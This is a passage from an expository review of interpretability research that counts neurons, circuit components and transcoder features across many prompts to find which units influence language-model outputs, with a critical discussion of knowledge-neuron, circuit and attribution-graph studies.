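The method doesn't transfer directly to GNNExplainer, because a mask fitted to one receptive field can't make predictions for another. It could work for graphs that have the same nodes, such as patients' protein networks, if each local explanation were a linear model over the same genes.

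## Language models: counting neurons and features across prompts

Words and genes are inputs to a model, but researchers also count a model's internal units. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between words, and an MLP block of neurons transforms the information at each word. Researchers explain the model's responses to many prompts and select the units that recur in the explanations. Testing whether a unit that recurs often also influences the output is easier here than for genes, because the same neurons are present for every prompt and researchers can set one to zero and measure what changes.

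### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. BERT has 12 layers of 3,072 candidate neurons each, or 36,864 in total. The method has four steps for each fact.

1. Write several prompts that express the fact differently, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". The researchers had about nine per fact on average.
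2. For each prompt, score the neurons with Integrated Gradients, using the correct answer's probability as the output and an activation of zero as the baseline.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score for that prompt.
4. Of these, keep the neurons that more than 70% of the prompts share.

With nine prompts, a 70% threshold means a neuron must pass step 3 at least seven times. Dai and colleagues adjusted this threshold for each relation, such as "capital of", in steps of five percentage points until facts had between two and five neurons on average. The final average of 4.13 therefore reflects the procedure, and doesn't show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

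As a control, they scored neurons by activation alone and applied the same sharing rule. They then set the selected neurons to zero or doubled their activations.

| | Integrated Gradients | Activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
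| Change in the correct answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The sharing rule is meant to remove neurons that respond to a prompt's wording or grammar instead of the fact. Like counting words, it removes most random errors, but it always keeps a neuron that is active on nearly any text. For example, almost half of the control's neurons for one fact also belonged to a fact with a different relation, and setting them to zero had almost no effect.

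Both sets of neurons satisfied the sharing rule, so the difference between them comes from the scores. Dai and colleagues don't report the effect of suppressing neurons that have high Integrated Gradients scores but fail the rule. Their results support the combination of scores and sharing, but don't show how much the sharing contributes.

They also counted how often each neuron appeared across a relation's facts. To erase the relation, they set the outgoing weights of the 20 most frequent neurons to zero. Erasing places of birth raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, by 107% for that relation and by only 1% for others. Erasing work locations raised it by 141% for that relation and 10% for others. The frequently counted neurons mattered to those relations, although the experiment had no comparison with 20 other neurons.

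Dai and colleagues chose neurons with high counts across facts when erasing a relation, but to change a single fact, they kept only neurons shared by fewer than 10% of the relation's facts. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none for random neurons.

### The same rule finds grammar neurons

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the sharing rule to grammar. They examined whether BERT chooses "this" or "these" to match a noun, using 283 pairs of determiners and nouns in 1,000 sentence templates. The rule selected one neuron for all the pairs with "these" or "those". It selected a different neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that".

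Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of plural words that weren't used in the search, such as "both" and "several", so the neuron's effect was fairly general. But the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, fell too. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a grammatical rule.

Suppressing the selected neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical decisions. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. These results are compatible with the 29% drop in the correct answer's probability that Dai and colleagues found. For example, a fall from 0.90 to 0.64 is a 29% drop, but the model still gives the same answer.

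Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. This conclusion mainly challenges how Dai and colleagues interpret the neurons. A neuron can appear for every phrasing of a fact and affect the answer without representing the fact.

Later work has added more filters. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) reports that differences in activation are crucial for finding neurons tied to specific knowledge. It tests both how well suppressing these neurons removes the target knowledge and how much other knowledge survives.

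### Which units recur over 1,000 prompts?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested frequent units more directly. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the model's units and called the top 10% a circuit. They then selected every unit that appeared in at least half of the circuits (a selection rate of 0.5 or more).

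They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for individual neurons, and used two scoring methods. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if a unit's activation were replaced with its activation on a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two columns give the median share of a prompt's circuit that consists of frequent units.

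| Units | Number per model | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 234 to 1,188 | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Neurons | 229,376 to 350,208 | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Different prompts for the same task thus used mostly the same components but very different neurons. With EAP-IG, the frequent neurons make up about 0.4% to 0.8% of all neurons. The lower figure is 3.9% of the 10% of neurons that each circuit contains. The upper figure is twice that, because a frequent neuron can be missing from up to half of the circuits.

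Li and Subramani then set the frequent units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. For comparison, they removed the same number of random units of the same types from the rest of the model. Their measure is

necessity = (accuracy without the random units − accuracy without the frequent units) / original accuracy.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% without the random units and to 30% without the frequent ones, necessity is 0.5. Necessity was clearly positive for most tasks. It averaged about 0.51 for neurons, higher than for components, even though the frequent neurons made up little of each circuit. On Boolean logic, components recurred often but had low necessity, so a high selection rate didn't guarantee much influence.

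The recurring components were often important to every task. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own frequent components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Many of these components were the same MLP blocks, which made up more than 93% of the frequent EAP-IG components in both Gemma 2 models. Counting correctly identified influential parts of the model, but these parts are little help in understanding how it adds numbers in particular. Frequent neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

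Which components were frequent depended even more on the scoring method than on the task. With EAP-IG, the frequent components for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. For the same task, the overlap between EAP-IG and RelP was 0.23.

Units can also recur before a model has learned a task. Li and Subramani tracked reuse in another model, OLMo-2-1B, during training. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, while accuracy stayed around chance for most of training.

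The removal test is good evidence that frequent units matter more than random ones. But most of the random units had rarely or never appeared in a circuit, so they are a weak baseline. Ranking units by average score might work as well as ranking them by count, or better.

### Attribution graphs

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a ranking of neurons hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces a model's MLP blocks with a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs. This network uses a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as Michael Jordan or naming a sport.

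An attribution graph traces one response through these features. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the possible next words and the transcoder's errors. An edge's strength is the source node's activation multiplied by a weight. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from features for Jordan, through features related to basketball, to the word "basketball". Another runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general.

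To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strengths of the edges into each node and rescale them to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total strength of all paths between nodes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Suppose the output receives 0.6 of its input from feature X and 0.4 from feature Y, and Y receives half of its input from X. X's score for the output is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Ameisen and colleagues call this score influence, but "path score" is a clearer name here because the score is calculated from the graph without removing anything. Keeping only the nodes with high path scores typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, while the graph accounts for about 20% less of the behaviour.

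Path scores predict the effects of interventions fairly well. For pairs of features, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing one feature on the other's activation. However, the graphs treat attention as fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified the correct option.

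Another problem with counting features over many graphs is that one concept can be split across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. If four features each covered three of the prompts, each would have a selection rate of 0.25, even though the model used one of them every time. A feature for the prompt's format could have a rate of 1. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew, so their counts depend on its size.

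### Weights that hold across prompts

The weights between features also give a global picture, because they are the same for every prompt. For a source feature s and a later target feature t, Ameisen and colleagues define a virtual weight V, which measures how closely s's outputs to the layers before t match the input that activates t. Multiplying V by s's activation gives the part of the edge that doesn't pass through attention.

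The main obstacle is interference. Millions of features share a space with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap. As a result, two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them, and that weight has no effect on the model's responses. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that they studied single prompts with attribution graphs mainly to avoid this problem.

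Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, measured how a trained model's weights affect its training loss and found both helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of sizes.

Ameisen and colleagues instead adjust each weight according to how strongly the two features are active together:

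adjusted weight = V × E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)],

where a is a feature's activation and E is the average over many texts. Suppose the target's activations on four prompts are 0, 0, 1 and 3. Source A has a virtual weight of 2 and activations of 4, 2, 0 and 0. It is never active with the target, so its adjusted weight is 0. Source B has a virtual weight of only 0.5, but its activations are 0, 0, 1 and 2. The average product is 7/4 and the target's average activation is 1, so B's adjusted weight is 0.875.

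With this adjustment, many more of the strongest connections made sense. But some tiny virtual weights became large only because their features were often active together. The adjustment also fails for suppression. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the adjusted weight is close to zero even though the connection is important.

Frequency counts also miss features whose inactivity matters, because attribution graphs normally include only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that represent being unable to answer. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, its answer depends on those suppressed features being inactive, but they don't appear in the graph.

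Restricting the analysis to a narrow task worked better. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition problems and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 fed into features for sums that end in 5. They used the count only as a very low threshold, so features for unusual sums could survive.

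### Counting features over many graphs

Few studies test whether the features that recur in the most attribution graphs are also the most influential. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) provides a tool that pools a feature's scores over several phrasings of a fact, but doesn't evaluate the tool. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) selects the features that best predict a model's internal signal for a concept, such as toxicity, and then checks how often they recur. These features appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts 6 to 21 times as often as random features. This suggests that useful features tend to recur, but many recurring features could still be useless.

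In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do test the features with the highest counts. They studied language models that extract facts from conversations (Write), decide whether to add, update, delete or leave stored facts (Manage), and use those facts to answer questions (Read). For each operation, they traced 200 correct responses and counted how often each feature recurred. They then set the ten most frequent features to zero on held-out examples and measured how much the probability of the model's top prediction changed. The table shows the difference between this change and the change after removing random active features from the same layers.

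| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the 4B model, ten frequent features had a very large effect on all three operations. In the smallest model, the effects for Write and Read were indistinguishable from zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models learn to manage memories before they can reliably extract or use them. But all the traced responses were correct, including the smallest model's. Its frequent Read features were active only on formatting, which is the same in every Read prompt, so they can recur without affecting the answer. The count may therefore have missed the features that produced the answers, or the answers may have depended on attention, which this analysis holds fixed.

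The effect also depends on the number of features removed. For Write, removing the top 100 features instead of the top 5 raised the effect from 0.131 to 0.358 in the 8B model. In the 4B model, the effect was already 0.697 with ten features and rose only to 0.721 with 100. Mao and colleagues infer that larger models spread the computation over more features.

Features that belong to the prompt's template can also have high path scores. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, compared the graphs for two prompts, one about the capital of the state containing Dallas and one about the capital of the state containing Oakland. The graphs shared 119 features that had the same role in both, and these features accounted for about half of each graph's total path score. They would rank highly in a count over many such questions, but they don't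 determine whether the answer is Austin or Sacramento.

Birardi and Paulo also report average Jaccard overlaps of 0.29 to 0.47 as evidence that features are stable across five phrasings of a prompt. However, they list 1,225 pairs for their 50 US examples, which is the number of ways to pair 50 examples with each other. The figures therefore seem to measure, at least partly, the overlap between different questions.

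One alternative to pooling all prompts is to group similar ones first. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) records which units each prompt's circuit contains, clusters the circuits into families, and summarises each family with a representative circuit. A unit that is essential to one family is then kept even if the circuits for other prompts don't contain it.

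Another option is to discount changes that also occur on unrelated prompts. Friedman and Song edited a model's weights to change one fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and compared the attribution graphs before and after. About 94% of the features in the new graph counted as newly active. Only 14% remained after they discarded changes no larger than those on prompts about other facts.

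Friedman and Song then tested features by altering them in the unedited model. Without that filter, their top 5% raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features with the highest path scores. The two sets suppressed the old answer about equally well (−42.4 and −41.3), and with the filter the path scores did better.

Birardi and Paulo's experiments suggest why suppression may be a weak test. They grouped features by what each one responded to on a few extra prompts, then suppressed the features for one answer and amplified those for another. On the US questions, the model gave the intended new answer in 31.4% of cases at the default settings, compared with 4.6% for random features from the same layers. But the random features eliminated the original answer in 83% of cases. In the other three subject areas, the random features eliminated it more often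 than the chosen features did.
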